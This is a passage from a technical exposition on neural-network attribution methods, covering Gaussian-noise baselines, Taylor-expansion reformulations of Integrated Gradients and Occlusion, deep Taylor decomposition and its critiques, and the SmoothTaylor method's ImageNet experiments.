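Deng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a Gaussian distribution around the input is a common choice when averaging attributions over baselines. This distribution is usually written $N(x, \sigma^2 I)$, where $I$ means that every variable gets independent noise of the same size. With this distribution, Expected Gradients uses the same baseline as the procedure above, but it takes gradients along the whole line from $b$ to $x$, while the Taylor expansion takes all its derivatives at $b$.

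In practice, Expected Gradients draws one random point on the line for each baseline. With $b = x + \varepsilon$ and a random fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, a single sample of the score is

$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sturmfels and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, which reverses the sign of every score. The error would not show in maps like theirs, which plot absolute values, but it matters to anyone who copies the formula to find out whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

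Noise can also be added to the training-data average, $\mu$, giving $b = \mu + \varepsilon$. The expected squared distance from the input is then $\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 + n\sigma^2$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this baseline approaches the average image instead of the input, so its distance from the input stays large. Attributions from two programs that use a "Gaussian baseline" with the same $\sigma$ can therefore account for quite different output differences, depending on where each program centers the noise.

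GradientSHAP, a version of Expected Gradients in the software library Captum, adds the noise to the other end of the line. It perturbs the input, picks a baseline from a set that the user supplies, and takes the gradient at a random point between the two. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline, that point is

$$b + \alpha(x + \varepsilon - b),$$

so it carries noise of $\alpha\varepsilon$. If the baseline is a black image or a training example, the noise slightly shifts a long path. With a Gaussian-perturbed baseline the noise is the whole path. Calling both methods "Expected Gradients with Gaussian noise" hides this difference.

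Reducing the variance of the Gaussian noise shrinks all the distances $d_i$ but leaves their ratios unchanged. Deng and colleagues favoured this noise in 2021 on the grounds that it keeps the distances similar across variables, but for two independent normal draws, one is at least ten times as large as the other in magnitude about one time in eight, whatever the value of $\sigma$. In a digit of 784 pixels, about 62 land within $0.1\sigma$ of their own value and get almost no score. Sturmfels and colleagues note that with any random baseline, a pixel can match its baseline by chance and disappear from the map. A single draw therefore still favours some pixels over others, though arbitrarily instead of by colour, and only averaging over draws removes this preference.

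### How far the noise moves the input

The squared length of the noise is a sum of $n$ squares that each average $\sigma^2$, so its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The length varies very little, with a standard deviation of about $0.7\sigma$ for any large $n$.

| Input | $n$ | $\sigma$ | Typical distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 digit | 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| 224×224 colour image | 150,528 | 0.5 | 194 | 0.35 |

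These distances are substantial compared with the distance to a black image. A digit made of 100 white pixels on black is 10 from a black image, so noise that is barely visible in any one pixel moves the digit more than a quarter as far as erasing it would. A uniformly mid-grey colour image is 194 from black, the same as its distance from its own noisy baseline at $\sigma = 0.5$.

The length of a change to the image is a poor guide to how much the output changes, because random noise mostly cancels. Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up all 784 pixels of a digit, each with weight 0.1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 moves the image by 2.8 and changes the unit's sum by 7.84. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ also moves the image by about 2.8, but typically changes the sum by only 0.28. Noise changes a weighted sum by about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$, where $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the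 weight vector. In an edge detector, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the uniform change has no effect on the sum, while the noise still changes it by about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$.

A Taylor expansion can fit well even when the baseline is far from the input in Euclidean distance, which is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The fit depends on how far the noise shifts the sums inside the network, and those shifts can be small even at a large distance.

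### Where the Taylor series converges

The sigmoid's Taylor series at 0 converges only within a distance of $\pi$ because the sigmoid's denominator, $1+e^{-z}$, is zero at $z = \pm\pi i$. Moving the expansion point to $z_b$ changes its distance from those two points, so the series there converges for all inputs closer to $z_b$ than

$$\sqrt{z_b^2 + \pi^2}.$$

If the unit's sum is $z_x$ at the input and $z_b$ at the baseline, this condition simplifies to $z_x^2 - 2z_xz_b < \pi^2$. For a saturated unit with $z_x = 6$, $z_b$ must be above 2.18. A baseline value of 5 meets this condition, but the value of 0 that produced the wild estimates in the previous section does not. As the sum goes from 5 to 6, the output changes by 0.00422. Truncating the expansion after orders one to four gives estimates of 0.00665, 0.00337, 0.00443 and 0.00418.

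For the unit that sums 784 pixels, the condition breaks only if the sum falls by at least 3.82. Noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ gives the sum a standard deviation of 0.28, so this almost never happens. At $\sigma = 1$ the standard deviation is 2.8, and about 9 per cent of draws break the condition. The theorem that equates interaction effects with Harsanyi dividends assumes a convergent series, and that assumption is more likely to hold with a nearby baseline than with a distant one.

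The limit of $\pi$ applies to one sigmoid, though, and stacking layers can shrink it. For example, in $s(10\,s(x) - 5)$, where $s$ is the sigmoid, the outer sigmoid's denominator reaches zero when $10\,s(x) - 5 = \pi i$. This happens at $x \approx 1.12i$, so the series at 0 converges only within a distance of 1.12. Larger weights make this distance smaller. The limit of $\pi$ therefore can't be used to choose a safe noise level for a trained network with several layers.

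### The fitting test on handwritten digits

Deng and colleagues checked their theorems on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28×28 greyscale pixels. They trained two kinds of model. The first was a second-order polynomial,

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i x_i + \sum_i\sum_j c_{ij}x_ix_j,$$

and the second was a three-layer network with sigmoid activations. For each digit they computed the attribution scores twice. The "actual" scores $a^*(x)$ came from running the attribution method as usual, and the "reformulated" scores $a(x)$ came from the Taylor terms and the weights in the corresponding theorem. They measured the disagreement as

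$$E = \mathbb{E}_x\,\frac{\lVert a(x) - a^*(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert a^*(x)\rVert_2}\times 100\%,$$

which is the length of the difference between the two lists of scores, relative to the length of the actual list, averaged over digits.

Nobody can compute infinitely many Taylor terms, so they kept only the terms of first and second order. With derivatives at the baseline, the reformulated scores for Integrated Gradients become

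$$a_i \approx d_i\Big(f_i + \tfrac12\sum_j f_{ij}\,d_j\Big).$$

For Occlusion-1, each mixed term counts in full:

$$a_i \approx f_i\,d_i + \tfrac12 f_{ii}\,d_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} f_{ij}\,d_id_j.$$

A digit image has 307,720 distinct second derivatives, one for each pair of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. That number is manageable, but a 224×224 colour image has about 11 billion. The formula for Integrated Gradients needs only weighted sums of these derivatives, which automatic differentiation can compute without listing each derivative.

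The test covered seven of the fourteen methods. Prediction Difference averages Occlusion-1 over several baseline values, and Occlusion-patch, as tested, masks 2×2-pixel squares.

| Method | Polynomial | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0 | 2.46% |
| Occlusion-patch, 2×2 | 0 | 2.36% |
| Prediction Difference | 0 | 2.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.12% | 0.82% |
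| Expected Gradients | 0.16% | 0.90% |
| Shapley value | 0 | 1.18% |

The polynomial column checks the algebra and the code. A second-order polynomial has no higher-order terms, so a correct reformulation must reproduce the scores exactly from any baseline. Deng and colleagues attribute the small errors for Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients to approximating the integral numerically. The zeros for Gradient×Input are uninformative, as noted earlier.

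They left out the methods that pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer, because the theorems for those methods concern single layers. They also left out Grad-CAM, which scores the features of a late layer instead of pixels, and do not explain why.

The theorem for Occlusion-1 assumes the same baseline value for every pixel, but the Gaussian noise in the test gives each pixel its own value. The result still holds because the proof doesn't use that assumption.

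### Why the errors are small

Every score in the test starts with the first-order term $f_id_i$, which is proportional to $\sigma$. The cutoff drops products of three or more distances, and the largest of these are proportional to $\sigma^3$. The relative error is therefore proportional to $\sigma^2$ when the noise is small.

For a single sigmoid with an input of 2 and a baseline of 3, the second-order expansion misses the true output difference by 8.6 per cent. The error falls to 2.0 per cent with the baseline at 2.5 and to 0.45 per cent at 2.25. Each halving of the distance between input and baseline divides the error by slightly more than four.

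So a tester can make the percentages for the sigmoid network almost as low as they like by reducing the noise. Halving $\sigma$ should reduce the 2.46 per cent for Occlusion-1 to about 0.6 per cent. Without the value of $\sigma$, a reader can't tell whether 2.46 per cent is a good result or only reflects small noise.

The errors suggest that the noise was small. When an omitted term involves three different pixels, Occlusion-1 gives the whole term to each pixel, while Integrated Gradients gives each a third. A digit has about 80 million such triples, far more than the third-order terms in which a pixel repeats. If the three-pixel terms dominate the error, Occlusion-1 should have about three times the error of Integrated Gradients. The measured errors are 2.46 and 0.82 per cent, a ratio of 3.0. Prediction Difference and Expected Gradients, which average the same two methods over baselines,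 have errors of 2.69 and 0.90 per cent, also a ratio of 3.0. This agreement is better evidence for the theorems than the small size of the errors, because the predicted ratio doesn't depend on $\sigma$.

The same reasoning roughly indicates the missing noise level. In a single saturated sigmoid, the error for Integrated Gradients is about $\delta^2/6$, where $\delta$ is the change in the unit's sum, so an error of 0.82 per cent implies that $\delta$ is about 0.22. By comparison, replacing the digit of 100 white pixels in the earlier example with a black image would change the sum by 10. The test network has more than one layer, so 0.22 is only an order of magnitude, but it suggests that the test baselines were very close to the inputs, as measured by the change in a unit's sum.

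The test could probably have caught a wrong theorem for Occlusion-1. If the theorem mistakenly gave each pixel half of every mixed term, the scores would be off by about $\delta/2$, or 11 per cent in the same saturated unit, which is well above the reported errors.

The test could not have detected a mix-up between Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. The expansion was cut off after order two, and the two methods' sharing rules first differ at third order, for terms such as $d_1^2d_2$, so their reformulated scores are identical. The sharing rule is the only difference between their theorems, and the proofs cover it even though the test does not.

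Because the digits and baselines are the same, the gap between 0.82 and 1.18 per cent must come from the actual scores. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for 784 pixels, and Deng and colleagues do not say how they obtained theirs. The obvious method is to sample random orders of the pixels. If they paired each order with its reverse, the result would be exact for a second-order polynomial, which matches the zero in the table, but only approximate for the sigmoid network. Sampling error may therefore account for part of the 1.18 per cent.

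The good fit does not extend to baselines far from the input. In the earlier saturated sigmoid example, the second-order estimate was about three times the true difference, even though the theorem and weights were the same and only the distance had changed. A user can still compute Integrated Gradients for a digit relative to a black image, but should not expect second-order terms at the black image to reproduce those scores.

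A low fitting error also does not make a method's maps useful, because the test only compares two ways of computing the same scores. Occlusion-patch fits slightly better than Occlusion-1, but it fails two of the three faithfulness principles in the 2023 evaluation, while Occlusion-1 fails one.

### ReLU networks

A single ReLU shows why Deng and colleagues excluded ReLU networks from this test. If the unit's sum is 0.1 at the input and −0.1 at the baseline, the slope at the baseline is zero, so the expansion predicts no difference in output, but the true difference is 0.1. If the two values are swapped, the expansion predicts −0.2, but the true difference is −0.1. The error is 100 per cent in both cases, and higher-order terms do not reduce it because they are all zero.

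When no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input, both points lie on the same linear piece, and the first-order terms alone reproduce the scores exactly. Smaller noise makes switches rarer, but a network with thousands of units will usually have some whose sums are close to zero. If a unit's sum is above zero by one standard deviation of the noise, the unit switches off in 16 per cent of draws. The fitting error for a ReLU network is therefore zero in some draws and large in others, and it need not fall in proportion to $\sigma^2$.

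The test left out ReLU networks, which was reasonable for checking the algebra because the theorems assume derivatives that these networks lack. However, the low errors in the table don't show how well a second-order expansion would fit the many image classifiers that use ReLUs. The test also did not include a softplus network.

### The earlier versions of the test

In 2020, Deng and colleagues also compared original and reformulated scores on MNIST and called them "almost consistent". The 2021 version repeats that claim in its introduction, but its main text reports no experiment. Both versions take the derivatives at the input, which raises the question of whether moving the expansion point improved the fit.

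When the baseline is near the input, expanding at the baseline or at the input should give almost the same estimate of the total output difference. In the sigmoid example with input 2 and baseline 2.5, the second-order expansion has an error of 1.98 per cent when taken at the baseline and 1.95 per cent when taken at the input.

For Occlusion-1, the input is a better expansion point than the noisy baseline. The method changes one pixel and leaves the rest of the image alone, so an expansion at the input only has to approximate the effect of that one change. The noisy baseline differs from the input in all 784 pixels, and an expansion there has to approximate the effect of all those differences. For a single sigmoid with equal weights on every pixel, the leading error is about 2,350 times as large from the baseline as from the input. Most of the 2.46 per cent for Occlusion-1 therefore probably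 comes from the choice of expansion point.

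## Averaging over many Gaussian expansion points

Earlier methods usually expanded networks around a root, an input where the network's output is zero. The constant term of the Taylor expansion is zero at a root, so the first-order terms add up to the output minus the remainder. But roots are hard to find in a deep network, and different roots give different attribution scores. SmoothTaylor (2020) avoids the search by averaging first-order expansions around many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added.

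### Expanding at a root

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, considered classifiers whose output is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent. An output of zero then marks the point of greatest uncertainty. Expanding at a root $x_0$ gives

$$f(x) \approx \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x_0)}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad f(x_0) = 0.$$

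They wanted the root to be close to the input to keep the remainder small, and they suggested averaging over roots if several are equally close. Averaging over expansion points therefore dates back to the root method, but there the output is zero at every point.

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate a good root with a photograph of a building among trees. Their root is the same photograph with the building blurred, so the trees and the sky get no score. To find such a point automatically, one can look for the nearest root:

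$$\min_{\xi}\ \lVert \xi - x\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\xi) = 0.$$

This search is slow for a large network, and it can fail because the problem may not be convex. Changes too small to see are sometimes enough to change a network's output completely, so even if the search succeeds, the nearest root may be unhelpful because it looks just like the input.

Montavon and colleagues tried the nearest root on a network with one hidden layer, which they trained to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. They accepted as the root the nearest point where the output was below a tenth of its original value. The resulting scores were mostly positive, but they added up to much less than the output.

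Their own method, deep Taylor decomposition, expands one layer at a time instead. It divides the output among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. For a single ReLU unit, a formula gives the root without a search.

The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 1)$ outputs 3 at the input $(2,1)$. The nearest root is $(1.4, -0.2)$, which gives scores of 0.6 for $x_1$ and 2.4 for $x_2$. If the inputs cannot be negative, as when they come from earlier ReLUs, Montavon and colleagues look for the root along a different line and find $(0.5, 0.25)$, which gives both variables a score of 1.5. Both pairs of scores add up to 3, but $x_2$ is four times as important as $x_1$ with the first root and equally important with the second.

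Layer-wise relevance propagation, the main method of Bach and colleagues, needs no expansion point. It divides each unit's score among the units below in proportion to what each contributed to the unit's sum. In the example the contributions are $2\cdot1$ and $1\cdot2$, so both variables again score 1.5. Bach and colleagues chose such rules largely by heuristics, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to give the rules a theoretical basis.

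### Objections to deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) argue in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that this basis is unsound. One of their objections concerns linear regions, the sets of inputs over which a ReLU network is a single linear function. A first-order expansion is only guaranteed to be exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge the region in which the root must lie.

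They then checked whether the roots chosen by the usual rules lie in that region, using 1,000 random inputs to an untrained network with three ReLU layers. Under one common rule, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. Two points in different regions can share a gradient, so the proportion of valid roots may be even lower. In 13.85 per cent of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input, which left no difference to explain. An untrained toy network cannot show how often this happens in practice, but it is enough to refute a general guarantee that the roots lie in the right region.

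Sixt and Landgraf also object that the theory leaves the choice of root too open. If the root stays fixed while a layer's input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient at $x$ multiplied by the distance to the root. With a root at zero, that is Gradient×Input. If the root moves with the layer's input, the result depends on how it moves. Suppose an input $a_1$ has the score $w_1(a_1 - \tilde a_1)$, where $\tilde a_1$ is the root. The expansion one layer down differentiates this score with respect to $a_1$, which gives

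$$w_1\left(1 - \frac{\partial \tilde a_1}{\partial a_1}\right).$$

This is zero if the root moves as fast as $a_1$, and $-2w_1$ if it moves three times as fast. The root can be in the same place in both cases. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of roots can justify almost any explanation.

Smooth activation functions would remove the linear regions, but each layer would then add another derivative. A 20-layer network would involve derivatives of order 20, and nobody knows how these behave.

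This dispute began in 2020, when Sixt, Granz and Landgraf showed that some propagation rules largely ignore a network's deeper layers. Arras and colleagues replied in 2022 with a test on questions about pictures of simple objects, in which one of the criticised rules highlighted the right objects very well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the problem might become serious only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup with a network that reached 93.47 per cent accuracy, and compared 1,000 attribution maps. Changing the question changed the map, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left it visually the same. They attribute the effect of the question to the network's design, which combines the question with every pair of image locations.

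Their result is strong evidence against the rule they tested, since a map that looks the same for "cube" and "sphere" does not explain why the network answered "cube". It does not apply equally to every version of the method. Sixt and Landgraf acknowledge that a later mixture of rules does respond to the class, although they still find it insensitive to the later convolutional layers. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, a 2024 paper, still gives the two original reasons for using nearby roots, a small remainder and no constant term.

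The objection about linear regions applies to a Gaussian-perturbed baseline at the network's input, because the noise can move the baseline out of the input's region. The objection about moving roots does not apply, because although the baseline moves with the input, no later expansion differentiates the scores.

### Deriving SmoothTaylor

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, start from the first-order expansion at an arbitrary point $z$:

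$$f(x) \approx f(z) + \sum_i f_i(z)\,(x_i - z_i),$$

where $f_i$ is again the partial derivative with respect to $x_i$. Since no single choice of $z$ stands out, they draw $R$ points and average the expansions:

$$f(x) \approx \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(z^{(r)}) + \sum_i\Big(\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_i(z^{(r)})\,(x_i - z_i^{(r)})\Big).$$

The score of variable $i$ is the average in the large brackets:

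$$a_i = \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f_i(z^{(r)})\,(x_i - z_i^{(r)}).$$

Goh and colleagues also write the score as an integral over a set of points. The printed integral has no probability weights, so its value would grow with the size of the set. They compute the average over $R$ points, which avoids this problem.

It remains to choose the points. For a classifier, points where the predicted class changes would be a natural choice, but Goh and colleagues worry that the ones found among the training data would be too far from the input for a good approximation. They use Gaussian noise instead, $z^{(r)} = x + \varepsilon^{(r)}$, which turns the score into

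$$a_i = -\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_i^{(r)}\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}.$$

They call the points $z^{(r)}$ "roots", although the output there is generally not zero.

In Deng and colleagues' terminology, a single SmoothTaylor draw assigns each variable its first-order term from the Taylor expansion at a Gaussian-perturbed baseline. SmoothTaylor omits the second-order terms, which Integrated Gradients divides among the variables.

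SmoothTaylor is also close to Expected Gradients with the same noise, except that it takes every gradient at the noisy baseline itself.

### The relation to SmoothGrad

Goh and colleagues took the idea of Gaussian sampling from SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up noisy gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradient over $R$ noisy copies of the image:

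$$\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon^{(r)} \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

They suspected that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To illustrate this, they moved an image in small steps towards a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. Every image along the way looked the same to a person, and the network classified each one correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed considerably, even relative to the largest derivative in the image.

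Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye and found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well, though the best level varied between images. The maps hardly changed beyond 50 samples. The researchers also applied the averaging to other gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients.

Later work has questioned this way of choosing $\sigma$ because it puts some noisy pixels outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these samples, up to 12.6 per cent of the total, as a source of noise in the map. SmoothTaylor draws its points in the same way, so it has the same problem unless the program clips or redraws the out-of-range values.

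Goh and colleagues state as a theorem that SmoothTaylor with Gaussian noise is a special case of SmoothGrad that averages the map $\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\cdot\varepsilon$. The theorem has a sign error. Since $z = x + \varepsilon$, the difference $x - z$ is $-\varepsilon$, so the printed formula reverses the sign of every score. The error would not change their experimental results, which use absolute values throughout.

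The term "special case" also overstates how closely SmoothGrad and SmoothTaylor are related. Both evaluate the same gradients, but SmoothGrad weights them equally, while SmoothTaylor multiplies each one by a random number that is negative as often as positive. If the gradient is the same at every sample, SmoothGrad returns that gradient, but SmoothTaylor returns the gradient times the average noise, which approaches zero as the number of samples grows.

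### Shattered gradients and linear regions

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied why gradients fluctuate so much. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and plotted the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar gradients and the plot looked like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, with each value unrelated to the next.

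In a ReLU network, the gradient is a sum over all paths through active units. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two unrelated inputs share a quarter of the units as active. Half the units active for one input are therefore also active for the other, so a path through $L$ layers that is active for one input is active for the other with probability $1/2^L$. They prove that the correlation between the two gradients falls at the same rate, to about 0.001 after ten layers.

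A noisy copy of an image resembles the original, so the correlation between their gradients should fall more slowly with depth than it does for unrelated inputs. By the same calculation, if the noise leaves 90 per cent of the active units active in every layer, the correlation after 24 layers is $0.9^{24}$, or about 0.08. If it leaves 99 per cent active, the correlation is 0.79. Even moderate noise could therefore produce a largely different gradient in a deep network.

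These results describe networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. They also find it much weaker in residual networks, where skip connections add a layer's input to its output. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation in such a network falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$. Goh and colleagues used trained networks with skip connections, so the theorem for plain networks does not establish that shattering caused their noisy gradients, though it is a plausible explanation.

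Noise can only average out these fluctuations if it reaches inputs with different gradients. Within one linear region every draw has the same gradient $g$, and the SmoothTaylor score is

$$a_i = -g_i\cdot\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\varepsilon_i^{(r)}.$$

With 100 draws, the average noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma/10$. Each pixel's score is therefore its ordinary gradient times a small random number. The score's sign is random, and more draws shrink it toward zero without adding information about the network.

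The amount of noise needed to leave the region varies between inputs. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, identified an input's region by recording which ReLUs were on, then counted how often this pattern changed along paths through input space. In trained networks, changes were rarer near the training images than far from them. Their networks were fully connected, unlike the image classifiers that Goh and colleagues used, but the result suggests that ordinary images may need more noise than random points.

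Goh and colleagues argue that with very small noise most samples stay in the input's linear region. This is unlikely to be literally true for large image networks. The first layer of DenseNet121 or ResNet152, the two networks they tested, has 802,816 ReLUs for a 224×224 image. If the values entering these ReLUs are normally distributed around zero and the noise shifts them by one ten-thousandth of their usual spread, about 25 of the ReLUs switch on or off. But so few switches probably change the gradient very little, so a weaker form of Goh and colleagues' explanation still holds.

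### The ImageNet experiment

Goh and colleagues compared SmoothTaylor with Integrated Gradients on the first 1,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each image, they explained the network's predicted class, whether or not it was correct. They used 50 steps for Integrated Gradients and between 10 and 200 draws for SmoothTaylor.

Their sensitivity measure is the area under the perturbation curve. They rank 15×15-pixel windows by average absolute score, then replace the 30 highest-ranked windows one at a time with uniform random values. At each step they try 50 random replacements, record the mean output as a fraction of the original output, and keep the replacement with the median output. A smaller area means that the output falls faster, so the high-scoring windows contain pixels the network depends on. If the output never changed, the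 area over 30 steps would be 30. The result depends partly on what replaces the pixels.

The other measure, average total variation, assesses smoothness. It is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels of the map, divided by the number of pixels. Goh and colleagues compute it for the map and for successively smaller, blurred copies, then take the area under the resulting curve. Smaller values mean smoother maps. A uniform map would score zero, so a smooth map is not necessarily informative.

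| Method | Gradients per image | DenseNet121, perturbation | DenseNet121, variation | ResNet152, perturbation | ResNet152, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 50 | 23.63 | 1.52 | 22.87 | 1.51 |
| Integrated Gradients, 1 uniform-noise baseline | 50 | 21.51 | 1.62 | 21.05 | 1.54 |
| Integrated Gradients, 20 uniform-noise baselines | 1,000 | 21.43 | 1.39 | 21.02 | 1.32 |
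| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 10 draws | 10 | 21.74 | 1.55 | 21.43 | 1.43 |
| SmoothTaylor, σ = 0.5, 200 draws | 200 | 21.13 | 1.16 | 20.86 | 1.07 |

SmoothTaylor with 200 draws has the best result in every column. On DenseNet121, it reduces the perturbation area by 2.50 compared with the zero baseline. But replacing the zero baseline with a single image of uniform noise reduces the area by 2.12, so most of the improvement comes from dropping the zero baseline. SmoothTaylor's area is only 0.30 lower than that of 20 noise baselines, and Goh and colleagues give no error bars. On ResNet152, SmoothTaylor loses its advantage over 20 noise baselines at $\sigma = 0.7$, where its area with 200 draws is 21.14.

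The smoothness results are clearer. SmoothTaylor's maps vary less than those of Integrated Gradients on both networks at all three main noise levels. SmoothTaylor also needs fewer gradients. With 10, it beats Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 50 gradients on perturbation area, and with 200 it beats the average over 20 noise baselines, which takes 1,000.

Goh and colleagues show example maps for SmoothGrad and the plain gradient but leave both out of the numerical comparison, so the numbers can't be used to tell whether multiplying the gradient by the distance to the noisy baseline improves on averaging the gradient alone. They also concede that layer-wise relevance propagation produces better maps, and recommend SmoothTaylor partly because it is easier to implement.

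Goh and colleagues suggest that SmoothTaylor helps less on ResNet152 because gradients shatter less in residual networks. The evidence for this is weak because DenseNet121 also has skip connections. The two networks also differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate this cause.

Next they varied the noise level, mostly with 100 draws:

| σ | DenseNet121, perturbation | ResNet152, perturbation |
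|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.45 | 23.00 |
| 0.001 | 23.60 | 23.14 |
| 0.01 | 23.90 | 23.46 |
| 0.1 | 22.03 | 21.44 |
| 0.3 | 21.24 | 20.83 |
| 0.5 | 21.25 | 21.00 |
| 0.7 | 21.39 | 21.37 |
| 1 | 21.88 | 22.16 |
| 2 | 23.54 | 24.48 |

The best range is about 0.3 to 0.7, measured on normalised pixels. If the networks used the usual ImageNet normalisation, which divides brightness by about 0.23, that is roughly 7 to 16 per cent of the pixel range. This largely agrees with the 10 to 20 per cent that Smilkov and colleagues chose by eye for a different network.

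SmoothTaylor does worse with very large noise because a first-order expansion becomes unreliable when the expansion point is so far from the input. At $\sigma = 2$, it does worse than Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on ResNet152 and about as well on DenseNet121.

At the other end of the table, increasing the noise a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, hardly changes the results. The formula for a single linear region suggests why. Each score there is a gradient times a random number, but the perturbation measure averages absolute scores over 225 pixels, which removes most of the randomness. The windows are therefore ranked by the size of their ordinary gradients, whatever the noise level. This effect may partly persist at larger $\sigma$, so a low perturbation area is not evidence that individual pixel scores, or their signs, are reliable.

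In Goh and colleagues' figures, the total variation falls as $\sigma$ increases within the main range, although they write in their discussion that it seems to rise. On DenseNet121 with 200 draws, it falls from 1.22 at $\sigma = 0.3$ to 1.12 at $\sigma = 0.7$. At $\sigma = 2$, however, it is higher than at $\sigma = 1$ on both networks.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Since linear regions differ in size between images, Goh and colleagues propose a separate $\sigma$ for each image. Their search starts at the average absolute value of the input variables. At each step it tests a value 0.1 higher and, if the result is worse, a value 0.1 lower. When neither helps, it reduces the step size by a tenth. It stops after at most 20 iterations, or earlier if it repeatedly fails to improve the result, and returns the best $\sigma$ found.

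The result it tries to improve is either the perturbation area or the total variation of the image's own map.

| Measure used to choose σ | DenseNet121, perturbation | DenseNet121, variation | ResNet152, perturbation | ResNet152, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation area | 19.55 | 1.14 | 19.30 | 1.05 |
| Total variation | 22.14 | 0.99 | 22.52 | 0.85 |

Adaptive noise gives a perturbation area of 19.55, far better than the 21.13 of the best fixed noise level. Goh and colleagues call the results conclusive evidence for adaptive noise. But they choose $\sigma$ by minimising the perturbation area and then evaluate the choice with the same measure, which favours the adaptive version.

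The problem would exist even if $\sigma$ had no effect. Both the Gaussian draws and the replacement pixels are random, so repeated tests of the same map-making procedure give different areas. The lowest of 20 independent, normally distributed results is on average about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. With 150 draws, the number used in the search, the best fixed level has an area of 21.19, and the adaptive version improves on it by 1.64. Random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.9 per image could produce that whole improvement. Goh and colleagues do not report the variation, so the size of the real gain is unknown.

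A fairer test would choose $\sigma$ for each image and then measure the area again with new draws and new replacement pixels. It would also tune Integrated Gradients for each image, for example by choosing the best of 20 noise baselines.

This bias does not affect the results on the measure that the search did not optimise. Choosing $\sigma$ for a low perturbation area gives about the same variation as the fixed levels. Choosing it for low variation makes the maps smoother but raises the perturbation area on DenseNet121 to 22.14, which is worse than any result from the main range of fixed levels. The perturbation area worsens even more on ResNet152. The smoothest map is therefore often not the one that best identifies the pixels the network uses.

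Searching by perturbation area also takes a lot of computation. One evaluation takes 30 steps with 50 replacements each, or 1,500 runs of the network. Twenty iterations with two trial values each would take 60,000 runs for one image, in addition to the gradients. Total variation takes much less because it is computed from the map alone.

### Do the scores add up to the output?

Goh and colleagues say that SmoothTaylor "loosely satisfies" completeness, just like Integrated Gradients. Their argument is that the noisy points should have almost the same output as the input, so that $f(z^{(r)})$ cancels $f(x)$ and only the scores remain. Rearranging their averaged expansion shows what the scores must then add up to:

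$$\sum_i a_i \approx f(x) - \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R} f(z^{(r)}).$$

If the outputs on the right are nearly equal, the scores add up to nearly zero, which is consistent with completeness but leaves almost nothing to explain. Scores from a root add up to the output itself, as the two scores of 1.5 did for the ReLU unit with output 3. Integrated Gradients scores with a black baseline also add up to nearly the whole output if the output at black is close to zero.

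Montavon and colleagues noticed this effect in 2015. When they placed the expansion point extremely close to the input, the constant term made up almost all of the output, and the scores did not account for it. They concluded that only the relative sizes of such scores are meaningful.

The approximation also gets worse after averaging. The table below uses the quadratic $x_1^2 + 3x_1x_2$ at $(2,1)$, with the draw from the previous section and its opposite.

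| | ε = (0.1, −0.2) | ε = (−0.1, 0.2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothTaylor score of $x_1$ | −0.66 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| SmoothTaylor score of $x_2$ | 1.26 | −1.14 | 0.06 |
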